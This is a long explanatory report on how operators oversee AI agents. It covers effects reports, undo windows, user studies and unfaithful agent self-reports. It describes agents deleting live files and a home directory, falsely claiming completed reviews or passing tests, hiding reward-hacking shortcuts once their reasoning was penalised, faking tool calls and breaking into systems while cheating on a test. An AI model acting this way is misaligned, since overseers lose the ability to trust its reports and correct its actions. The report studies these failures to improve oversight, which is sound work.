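Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions in several steps as the user tries to keep up, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. They also consider it unproven that better alignment will make supervision unnecessary, and add that flexible systems serving people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes.

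The third objection, that better tools and more transparency will solve the problem, matters most for the design of status displays. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that people seldom study explanations closely, that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface cures fatigue. The experiments partly support them. In the convoy study, an extra detail cancelled the benefit of an explanation. But Mercado's participants rejected more bad advice when they saw more of the agent's reasoning, and Sidekick's users left fewer errors without spending more time checking, so poor supervision is evidently not inevitable. Still, eight-minute sessions can't show whether a display works after six months of daily use, and Mitchell and colleagues are mainly worried about the long run.

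If delegating work leaves operators less skilled, they will also get worse at catching their own mistakes. A person who used to work in the test database by hand would find a count of 41,000 records alarming, but one who has always delegated the work might not. A clearer display can't supply that experience, so it would have to include the comparison, for example "41,000 records; the test database has 300."

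The paper suggests that developers could group related changes so that people can review them together, or have operators record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Organisations that use agents could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. In the test-records case, an operator might write down how many records they expect to lose before the agent counts them. That takes a few seconds and gives them an estimate to compare with the real number.

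Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the operator notices. This would also make alerts more worthwhile to answer. If one step in 1,000 is really wrong and the organisation plants errors in another nine, about 32% of the alerts from the detector in the earlier example would be true, counting those for planted errors, instead of 4.5%. Most of the true alerts would still be for planted errors, and answering them would take up the operator's time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring people's attention this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Operators who know their employer is counting missed errors may learn to spot the planted errors rather than the real ones.

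## Reporting what changed after an action

When an agent finishes a job, the operator usually gets an account of what it did, but often needs to know what changed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had a web agent add a pizza, garlic puffs and fries to an online order. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

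In that case less happened than the log suggested. A command can also do far more than its name suggests.

### The folder-link incident

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, so these details come from news reports about it, and nobody has independently confirmed the losses.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. The agent was supposed to copy the relevant files, then repair and test the copies without changing the originals. The first ten repairs went smoothly. The last one involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

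Antipov (2026) explains in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead somewhere else on the disk, in this case to the live project. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent had designed the script not to follow symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. Junctions aren't symbolic links, so the script followed them and deleted the files they led to.

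The script also destroyed most of the project's local Git store, where the version-control program keeps old versions of files. Git could still list 7,221 file paths but couldn't restore their contents, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. When the script finished, the agent wrote: "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

Written up as commands, the run might look like this:

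> I read the mirror script. It can't refresh an existing mirror. I wrote a cleanup script that doesn't follow symbolic links and ran it on the old mirror. It finished in 103 seconds.

Written up as effects, it might look like this:

> I deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 were in the old mirror, as planned, but 48,218 were in your LIVE project, which you told me to leave alone. I had assumed the mirror was separate from the live project, but 614 of its folders were links to the live project, and the script followed them. The file contents and history that Git stored on this computer are gone, leaving only a list of 7,221 paths, so the deletion can't be undone from Git here. There is no current remote copy. File-recovery software or Windows shadow copies might restore some files. It would be best not to use this disk until you have tried them.

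Every line of the first version is consistent with the published accounts, but nothing in it gives the operator a reason to check the live project. The second line is even reassuring, because it sounds as if the agent has dealt with links.

The effects also contradict two assumptions the developer may have made. An instruction to work on copies and leave the originals alone protects the originals only if the two are separate, and Git protects a project from deletion only if a copy of its history exists somewhere else. The news reports don't establish whether the developer had forgotten about the junctions or never knew about them, but the list of commands would not have helped in either case.

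By the time of this report, the files were gone. But the links existed before the deletion and the remote copy was already missing, so a report on one of the earlier repairs could have mentioned both while the project was still intact. This is one reason to write reports on harmless actions.

A similar case shows that an accurate list of commands can mislead. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent that was testing whether a script would refuse dangerous deletions. The test correctly identified the home directory of the developer, Sebastien Guillemot, as dangerous to delete, but the cleanup step then deleted it because it reused the same variable name. "Safety test passed, cleaned up afterwards" would have been a fair summary of the commands, but it would not have told the operator that the home directory had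 been deleted.

### How to make a report of effects

Reports of what changed usually start with two snapshots of the system, one taken before the agent starts and one after it finishes. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software, compares the two and lists every item the agent added, deleted or updated. This works regardless of how the agent did the task, but only for the part of the system that the snapshots cover. In the folder-link case, comparing snapshots of only the mirror's own files would have shown exactly the 7,332 deletions that were planned.

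The agent does not cause every difference. Timestamps change by themselves, and customers keep placing orders in a live database. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) presents a method for measuring the damage that agents do. The method ignores columns that its designers have listed as changing by themselves. If they forget to list one, the method overcounts the damage.

The action record helps separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. But it can't replace the snapshots, because a single entry such as "ran cleanup script" may represent 55,550 deletions.

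The software can then compare the changes with the request. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with sets:

unrequested changes = changes made − (changes requested + routine bookkeeping)

The minus sign means "leave out everything in the brackets". In the folder-link case, subtracting the 7,332 planned deletions from the 55,550 actual ones leaves the 48,218 live files.

The benchmark tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11 o'clock, and the mistake to avoid is also sending new invitations to outside partners. The models achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs, but made an unrequested change in 12.8% of those successful runs. In about half of all runs with unrequested changes, people outside the organisation could see at least one of them.

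The 12.8% figure falls to 4.1% without the ambiguous requests, for which the benchmark counts any change the agent makes before asking a question. The models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether a change did any harm. Still, a user who checked only whether the meeting had moved would have missed the invitations.

A long list of unrequested changes should be ordered, and an effects report could put the most severe first. *No Task Fails Every Time* uses three classes of severity: recoverable details, damage to the state of someone's work, and changes that are destructive or reach outsiders.

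The comparison is harder outside a benchmark, where nobody lists the permitted changes in advance and the software has to infer them from the operator's words. It also fails in the test-records case, because all 41,000 deletions match the request and the list of unrequested changes would be empty. The report therefore has to describe the requested changes too, using facts from the system that carried them out: "Deleted 41,000 records from the LIVE customer database."

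Some effects are difficult to capture even with good snapshots:

- **Outside services.** Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, point out that remote services may offer neither snapshots nor an undo function. For these, the report may have only the agent's request and the service's reply, and should label the effect as unchecked.
- **Delayed effects.** An agent might turn on a rule that deletes old records every night. A snapshot a minute later shows a changed setting and no missing data, so the report has to spell out what the setting will do and when.
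- **Messages that people have read.** The report can list the recipients, but it can't show that one of them has already cancelled a trip because of the message.
- **Skipped checks.** An insurance record can look correct even if the agent never verified the customer's identity. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, adds separate checks for requirements that the state of the database can't establish.

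The surrounding software should produce the list of effects, because the agent may stop before it can report them. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small open-weight models on nine database systems. In at least one in five cases where an agent did damage, it gave no usable report, usually because it had already used up its allowed turns. Larger models may do better, but any agent can crash before it reports.

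### What the agent assumed

If the operator and the agent understood a request differently, comparing the changes with the request can't reveal it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two of the twelve participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

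Anyone who had read "I assumed you don't live in Washington" could have immediately judged whether the assumption was right. The operator knows the answer, but the agent can't easily check it.

An agent makes too many choices to list them all, so a report has to pick out the ones that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well models can do this. They took 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something. They hid the objection and asked a second model to identify the decision the user should check. In one example, an agent's cleanup risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

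The best of the eight models scored only about 0.52 out of 1 for identifying these decisions. The researchers built a tool that groups related evidence before the model reads it, which helped most of the models on this test. With scores this low, an automatic list of assumptions would probably leave out many that matter, so the operator shouldn't take a short list to mean that the agent assumed little else.

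### What can still be undone, and until when

An operator who finds an error in the report needs to know whether there is still time to correct it. Suppose the job in the test-records case had also triggered some emails and turned on a nightly deletion rule. The report might include this table:

| What changed | How to undo it | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| 41,000 records deleted from the LIVE customer database | Restore those records from last night's backup; today's changes to them will be missing | Sunday, when the backup expires |
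| Nightly deletion rule turned on | Turn the rule off | 02:00 tonight |
| "Account closed" emails sent to 212 customers | No way to recall them; send a correction | As soon as possible |

The second row has the earliest deadline although nothing has gone wrong yet, which an operator could easily miss in a list of commands.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the action. By default, the database Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. Kaya and colleagues found no permanent loss of protected records in 432 trials on Cassandra, compared with losses in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The gap is partly due to the test, since the researchers had cleared the log that might have restored MySQL's data. In more than half of the trials with losses, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy. But an operator who is used to one database could easily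 expect the same protection from another.

The report should also state where the backup is. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted the live database and its automated snapshots. The data came back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. Kaya and colleagues, who recount the case, observe that the data survived in a layer the agent couldn't reach, as it did in the Replit and PocketOS deletions. In the folder-link case, the script could reach the Git store. Without a proper backup, recovery depends on luck and effort. Guillemot got most of his data back by piecing together Git data, session logs and other traces.

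Saved states make recovery more predictable. Many tools call them checkpoints, although saving one requires no approval. Most saved states cover only the agent's own working environment. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that corrects a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. Restoring an earlier local state removes the report but leaves the database changed, so the local state no longer matches the database.

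The Planarian system pairs local snapshots with "compensating actions", which reverse earlier changes on a remote service. For a database, it stores the original values of the rows that the agent changes so it can put them back later. Restoring the whole database from a backup would also erase every order that customers had placed since the backup. Planarian can't take back a message that someone has read. In tests on system and database administration, it added only 1% to 3% to task time.

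Delaying an action can give the operator time to cancel it. For example, software can hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, and Railway waits 48 hours before it permanently deletes a volume. But some actions are useful only if they take effect immediately. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, the agent was told that the disk was 95% full and that it should free some space now, which it could not do if the deleted data stayed on the disk for another week.

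How long should the delay be? Suppose that each day, half of the operators who haven't yet noticed a particular error notice it. The share who notice within *t* days is then 1 − 0.5ᵗ:

| Time in which the operator can undo the action | Share who notice in time |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3% |
| 1 day | 50% |
| 2 days | 75% |
| 7 days | 99% |

These figures are invented, and real errors often stay hidden until somebody needs the missing data. If the accounts department uses the old customer records only at the end of the month, a week-long undo period may be no better than an hour-long one. It makes sense to keep the undo available until people have next used what the agent changed.

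### How well people check an agent's work

The user studies give little support for the idea that more detail helps people find errors. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that shows screenshots and a written trace of its steps. Participants could watch, correct and redirect the agent, but the final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium question. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

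In the second study, the researchers tested three shorter formats, always with the full trace available beside them. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is some evidence for reporting outcomes rather than steps, but participants did different tasks with each format. They also took longest with the list of requirements, spending an average of 542 seconds on each wrong answer, compared with 427 for the flowchart and 294 for the linked text.

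The third study compared the ordinary trace with one that added requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 14 participants. Its system picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and replays the agent's clicks and filters, so that the user sees each page as the agent left it. In the control trials, participants had a trace and ordinary links to the pages. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published averages.

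| | Trace | Trace with requirements and assumptions | Trace with links | Trace with replayed pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| Wrong answers caught (in HANSEL, also corrected) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
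| Average time per task | 233 s | 221 s | 168 s* | 130 s* |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

*Only tasks that participants got right.

Participants didn't catch any more wrong answers with the list of requirements and assumptions. Those who did catch one took about 15% less time with the list, but there were so few people that this could be chance. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the list than without it (4.8 compared with 3.6). The researchers had marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, and they suspect that the green check marks contributed to this confidence.

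HANSEL saved more time, about 22%, a statistically significant difference. The improvement in accuracy was not significant, although confidence rose sharply. Sidekick's replay may have similar benefits, but its experiment didn't test the replay separately.

Neither study varied the length of the trace alone, so they don't show whether a longer one ever helps. They do suggest that most of a trace isn't worth the reader's time. When Zhang and colleagues examined 96 web tasks, only a quarter of the agents' steps contained anything a person would need to verify the answer. The participants also knew they were supposed to check, and several told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that they wouldn't try as hard in everyday life. Apart from the pizza and recipe tasks, these tests involved answers to questions. An experiment on effects would have people look for deleted files or unwanted invitations,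 preferably including some caused by their own mistaken instructions.

Many developers read only the agent's closing summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the action records in more than 5,000 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and its summary made four claims. On average, the summary referred to about one action in eleven. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone, it scored 0.20 out of 1.

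A summary can sensibly leave out most of the agent's actions, since many of them only read files or run searches. Four lines can make an excellent summary if one of them is about the live project. But the operator can judge very little about whether the work is sound from how detailed the summary is. The share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

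## Whether the agent's own account can be relied on

In the test-records case, the agent's self-report might be "Done, I removed the old test records." The software, not the model, writes the action record, which would list a connection to the live database and a delete command. Nothing in that record would support the word "test", which the agent took from the operator.

Self-reports can also be wrong about whether the agent completed the task. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a final report as unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task when the record does not support that conclusion. An agent that fails and says so has reported faithfully, so honest reporting is separate from competence.

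### How the account and the record come apart

A model can only report what is still in its context. A note such as "I haven't checked whether a backup exists" can get lost when the software compresses a long conversation, or when an agent resumes a job from an earlier session's notes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever continues the work will read the report instead of retracing the actions, so nobody may ever recheck a false claim that gets through once.

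Doubts can also disappear when a main agent reports the results of work it has delegated. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, a user's program played no sound. A delegated assessment suggested that one audio component might not be receiving the signal. The main agent told the user that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data", although nobody had isolated the cause. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, that the model can relay sub-agents' claims without verifying them (cited in Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*).

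The agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions, because the action record doesn't include them. Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes models that learned in training to pick whatever answer a hint in the prompt favoured, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. The models then argued for A without mentioning the professor. The PocketOS agent's explanation of its deletion may likewise leave out the real reason.

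An agent's report can also reflect what it planned rather than what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared what agents planned, did and reported in 2,327 sessions. When an agent kept to its plan, its report typically matched its actions slightly better than it matched the plan. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled that plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse because it compares only the order of broad types of action. Still, an operator who has approved a plan has little reason to question a report that matches it.

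### How often agents misreport their work

Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real coding sessions against the records. They found at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support in 162 reports (37%), and 100 reports had two or more. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the figure may not hold for company software.

The researchers collected 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, to find out what types of claim go wrong. Some of the claims belong to more than one type.

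| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the next try. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed the audio component without isolating the cause. |
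| Evidence about something else | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy server was still running the old version. |

In many of these cases the agent had done real work and real tests had passed, but neither established the result it claimed. These are only the claims that users noticed, so the ones they missed may be of different types. Users typically had to send three more messages to clear up a disputed claim.

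Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report similar findings from the same collection of sessions. They read 99 claims that simple matching couldn't connect to the log, and found no supporting action for 63. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. A language model that judged the same claims accepted 37 of those 63, which is a reason not to use an untested model as the checker. The sample was deliberately difficult, so 63 out of 99 isn't a general error rate.

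Smyth and colleagues tested reporting under controlled conditions. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as a security audit, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of those incomplete runs:

- 53% explicitly claimed a complete review
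- 28% didn't mention the gap
- 20% admitted it

All the files for a job would have fitted in the model's context, so lack of room doesn't explain the gaps. The false claims also hid defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that somebody still had to check the rest.

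In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to use sub-agents led them to open more files. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of those runs, depending on the model. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work.

Developers have started to measure how honestly their models report. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the related problem of made-up facts, and the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, puts the improvement at more than two thirds.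 thezvi also complains that Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that the new one always came out ahead.

Such scores are hard to compare across companies, but on Smyth and colleagues' common test, Claude Opus 5 misled the user in 59% of its incomplete runs and the three GPT-5.6 models did so in 94% of theirs. Newer models may do better. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan found cheating in only 0.8% of runs by GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% by Claude Fable 5.2. An agent that cheats less has less cheating to hide, but it could still claim to have read a file it never opened.

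### What users notice and what they fear

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) is based on users' complaints instead of tests. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They drafted a list of failure types from 120 posts that described failures, then had a language model search larger samples for missing types until it found no more. The final list had 23 types in seven groups. A classifier found 6,623 instances of failure described in 4,367 posts.

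| Group | Number of types | Share of instances | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 3 | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
| Failure to follow instructions or plans | 4 | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took |
| Misjudged authority | 6 | 15.7% | Acting outside the task |
| Social conduct | 4 | 6.8% | Unwarranted confidence |
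| Exposing information | 1 | 2.5% | |
| Passing a check but missing its purpose | 1 | 1.9% | |

Agents misrepresented what they had done in 679 instances, about one in ten. One user learned only later that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it had reported updating. Agents also misstated the condition of the system they were working in (213 instances), their own tools (204) and their sources (52). The Replit agent misstated the system's condition when it falsely said that Lemkin couldn't restore his data.

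The Reddit posts show that these failures happen, but not how often. They lean towards communities that discuss coding, and people tend to post about what is unusual or annoying. In a check against human judgement, the classifier was usually right when it flagged a failure but found only about two thirds of them. Most importantly, an operator who believed a false report has no reason to post about it, so the posts probably undercount misrepresentation.

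The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a failure they had experienced, only 36 described a specific one, and these covered just 14 of the 23 types. Each participant then read short scenarios for five types, and every type was familiar to at least one person. How often a type appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03).

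Participants also rated each failure from 1 to 5 for severity and for how easy it would be to notice. The types they rated more severe were generally those they thought harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Reporting actions that never happened was among the severe, hard-to-notice types. Misstating available tools, such as denying access to email when the agent had it, received the lowest severity rating, 1.8.

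These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, with only 14 to 17 people judging each type. Nobody measured whether participants would catch a false report in their own work. People who had experienced a failure rated it less severe than those who hadn't, and easier to notice than did those who merely thought it plausible. Experience may have taught them what to look for, or the pattern may arise because people know they have experienced a failure only if they noticed it. Some participants may also have assumed that anything hidden must be serious.

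Mittal and colleagues also looked at the state of research and found 214 markers of activity, such as influential papers, benchmarks and workshops. Only 20 dealt with agents working on a user's behalf. Researchers studying misrepresentation mostly score a model's outputs in settings where no user depends on them.

### Training that rewards looking finished

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for false claims of completion. A grader that sees only the agent's summary may score a convincing but false claim of success above an honest admission of incomplete work, so training would reward the false claim. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and agents would make false claims only when the work became tedious. Their benchmark doesn't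 test either explanation.

Some evidence supports the first. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still did badly on Smyth and colleagues' test, though they might have done worse without this training.

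Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training against shortcuts also penalised the model for admitting them in its written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting the reward without doing the task as intended. Over the run, wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

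If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and their number rose by 26%, it would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 out of 126 at the end, about four times as many. This is only a rough estimate, because the 26% refers to features that go with shortcuts, not to the shortcuts themselves. In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change.

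OpenAI had earlier found much the same thing. A model penalised for stating its intention to cheat kept cheating but learned to hide the intention, as Landymore explains in *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired*. OpenAI's paper, *CoT Monitoring*, adds that a small amount of such training did improve behaviour. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, Google now avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

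Reports to operators could come under the same pressure as written reasoning. If admitting "I opened only 14 of the 20 files" lowers an agent's score, the easiest way to raise the score is to leave that sentence out without reading the other six files. Operators can add to this pressure if they mark down honest reports of failure and the developer trains on their ratings.

Rewarding admissions seems better, and Siegel and Turpin report that models trained to acknowledge the hints in a prompt almost always did so. But a model can also exploit that reward by adding too many caveats, and an operator faced with twenty of them will probably overlook the one about the live database. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model was adding too many caveats because a reward meant for honesty favoured them, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento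 de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026). Anthropic went back to a version saved three days earlier and changed the training environment.

Yang and colleagues propose a test for both problems. An evaluator would score three reports of the same piece of work: one overstated, one accurate and one full of needless hedging. The score for the work should stay the same, and only the accurate report should get a high score for reporting.

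### What the software should state and what only the model can

The most direct remedy is to link each claim to the line of the action record that supports it. That line has to support the claimed result, not just show that the agent did something. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported "All clean" after a code checker printed "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." That line shows that the checker ran, but not that it found no errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that no logged action verified.

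Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses a language model to compare each claim with the records, guided by their list of error types. The researchers judged that 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful and that it found 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same model found only 60% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. FaithDetector also flagged some claims needlessly, such as one that an installation had created a certain file. It flagged that claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, although such installations normally create it.

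Nobody has tested whether FaithDetector helps readers make better decisions. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, people who accepted wrong answers were more confident when they saw green check marks, which is a reason for caution. The statement "I deleted the old test records" would link to a delete command that ran without error, so the link would appear to support the operator's mistaken belief.

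Another remedy is to label each item as checked, unchecked or not done. For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that it started with the stand-in and that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". The agent shouldn't assign these labels alone, since most agents with incomplete reviews didn't say so even when asked about scope. Software can instead count the files the agent opened, as Smyth and colleagues did. It should label them "opened" rather than "reviewed", because in 18% of the runs where agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

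Software should also report the mode and the effects, but this works only if the agent can't alter the record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by the evaluation group METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

The model still has to supply its assumptions, its doubts and its reading of the request, because no log contains them. A report on the test-records job could combine the two sources like this:

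| Report | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connected to the LIVE customer database | Connection settings | Checked |
| 41,000 records deleted | Counts before and after | Checked |
| Documentation updated to match | File changes | Unchecked: nobody has tested the new instructions |
| Backup made before the deletion | No backup command in the action record | Not done |
| "I assumed every record here was a test record." | Model | Please confirm |
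| "I'm not sure the date shows when a customer was last active." | Model | Please confirm |

The operator can't verify that the agent has listed all its doubts, so a report that lists none doesn't guarantee that the agent had none. But a stated assumption can be useful even if it wasn't what led the agent to act, because the operator can check it. For example, if the agent states that "every record here was a test record", the operator only has to compare that with the database name at the top of the report.

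## What published rules ask of AI agents

Several AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and the EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of some AI systems. These rules can be compared by whether the agent must make its mode known, give notice before acting, report effects, and act on signs that the operator has made an error.

OpenAI's Model Spec covers agents in particular detail. A new version, released on 29 October 2026, groups the rules under five values and treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the new version with an earlier one and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. The version OpenAI (2025) published a year before is therefore still a fair guide to the rules for agents, apart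 from a few changes.

### The agreed scope of autonomy

An agent that asked before every step would be useless for long jobs, so the 2025 version let an agent act alone within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which parts of the job the agent may take on, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask.

The agent can propose the scope itself. In OpenAI's example, a user asks it to plan and book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent lists the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It also says that it assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the new version keeps this example, and that the agent may never exceed the agreed limits, even if doing so would benefit the user.

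The 2025 version also called for a record of the scope that the platform could check, enforce and audit. It suggested five fields, which could look like this in the test-records case:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Database client |
| latest_time | 18:00 today |
| max_cost | $0 |
| tool_constraints | Test database only; at most 500 deletions |
| additional_details | "Old" means more than two years old |

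This record could prevent the damage even if the operator never notices the mistake. An operator who believes the agent is connected to the test database will agree to "test database only", and software that compares this entry with the actual connection will block the first deletion. An entry such as "the connected database" would offer no protection, because it also describes the live database. OpenAI gave these fields only as an example of a format.

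Every scope also needed a time limit, after which the agent had to stop until the user confirmed a new scope. Sub-agents had to work within the same scope and obey the same requests to stop. The new version adds that the model may not get around a restriction by delegating, as thezvi notes.

A scope can also come from the product's design, and OpenAI comes close to addressing modes in an example of this. ChatGPT shows that the option "auto-apply code" is on, the user asks for a fix, and the changes go straight into their code editor. OpenAI treats this as good behaviour and doesn't require the agent to mention the setting. But the setting is the only evidence that the user understands the scope, and they may have switched it on earlier and forgotten about it.

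OpenAI explains that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. The explanation does not require ChatGPT to tell the user about this.

### Controlling and communicating side effects

The rule "Control and communicate side effects" covers effects such as spending money, sending emails, deleting files and widening access. The agent should minimize these effects and prefer actions it can easily reverse without help. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup, do a dry run or write down how to undo the damage.

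OpenAI illustrates this with a user who wants to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and to delete "old promotional emails from the last 6 months". In the good response, the agent warns that both could be hard to undo. It offers to show a list of the newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. In the bad response, the agent starts without warning the user or offering these alternatives.

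Archiving protects the user even if they only skim the list, and they may well need that protection here. The request could refer to emails from the last six months or to those older than six months. The agent doesn't ask which, and it offers no list of these emails, so the user could easily approve the wrong ones, though archiving would at least let them get those emails back.

Elsewhere, OpenAI distinguishes actions that a request logically requires from actions that go further. The agent should announce the required ones but needn't wait for approval. In the test-records case, the operator asked for a deletion, so under this rule the agent could announce it and proceed. Its only reason to slow down would be the advice about backups and dry runs.

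The new version moves the rule on side effects from the "root" level, where nobody can override it, to the "user" level, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI also gave clearer guidance on authorisation. thezvi regrets the move but reports the view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Under the 2025 definitions, though, developers as well as users can explicitly override a user-level rule. A company that builds a product on the model could presumably tell it to skip the notice, and the user might never know.

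One part of the rule, still at root level, requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. This should stop an agent from being careless with data that merely looks artificial. But an operator who wrongly believes that this is the test database might write "nothing in here is real", and the exception would then apply.

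The 2025 version required the model to be forthright in reporting its actions, especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, and to account for side effects, particularly those the request didn't clearly imply. This emphasis works better for the agent's own errors than for the operator's. The loss of 41,000 customer records is consequential, but the agent will report it as such only if it realises whose records they were.

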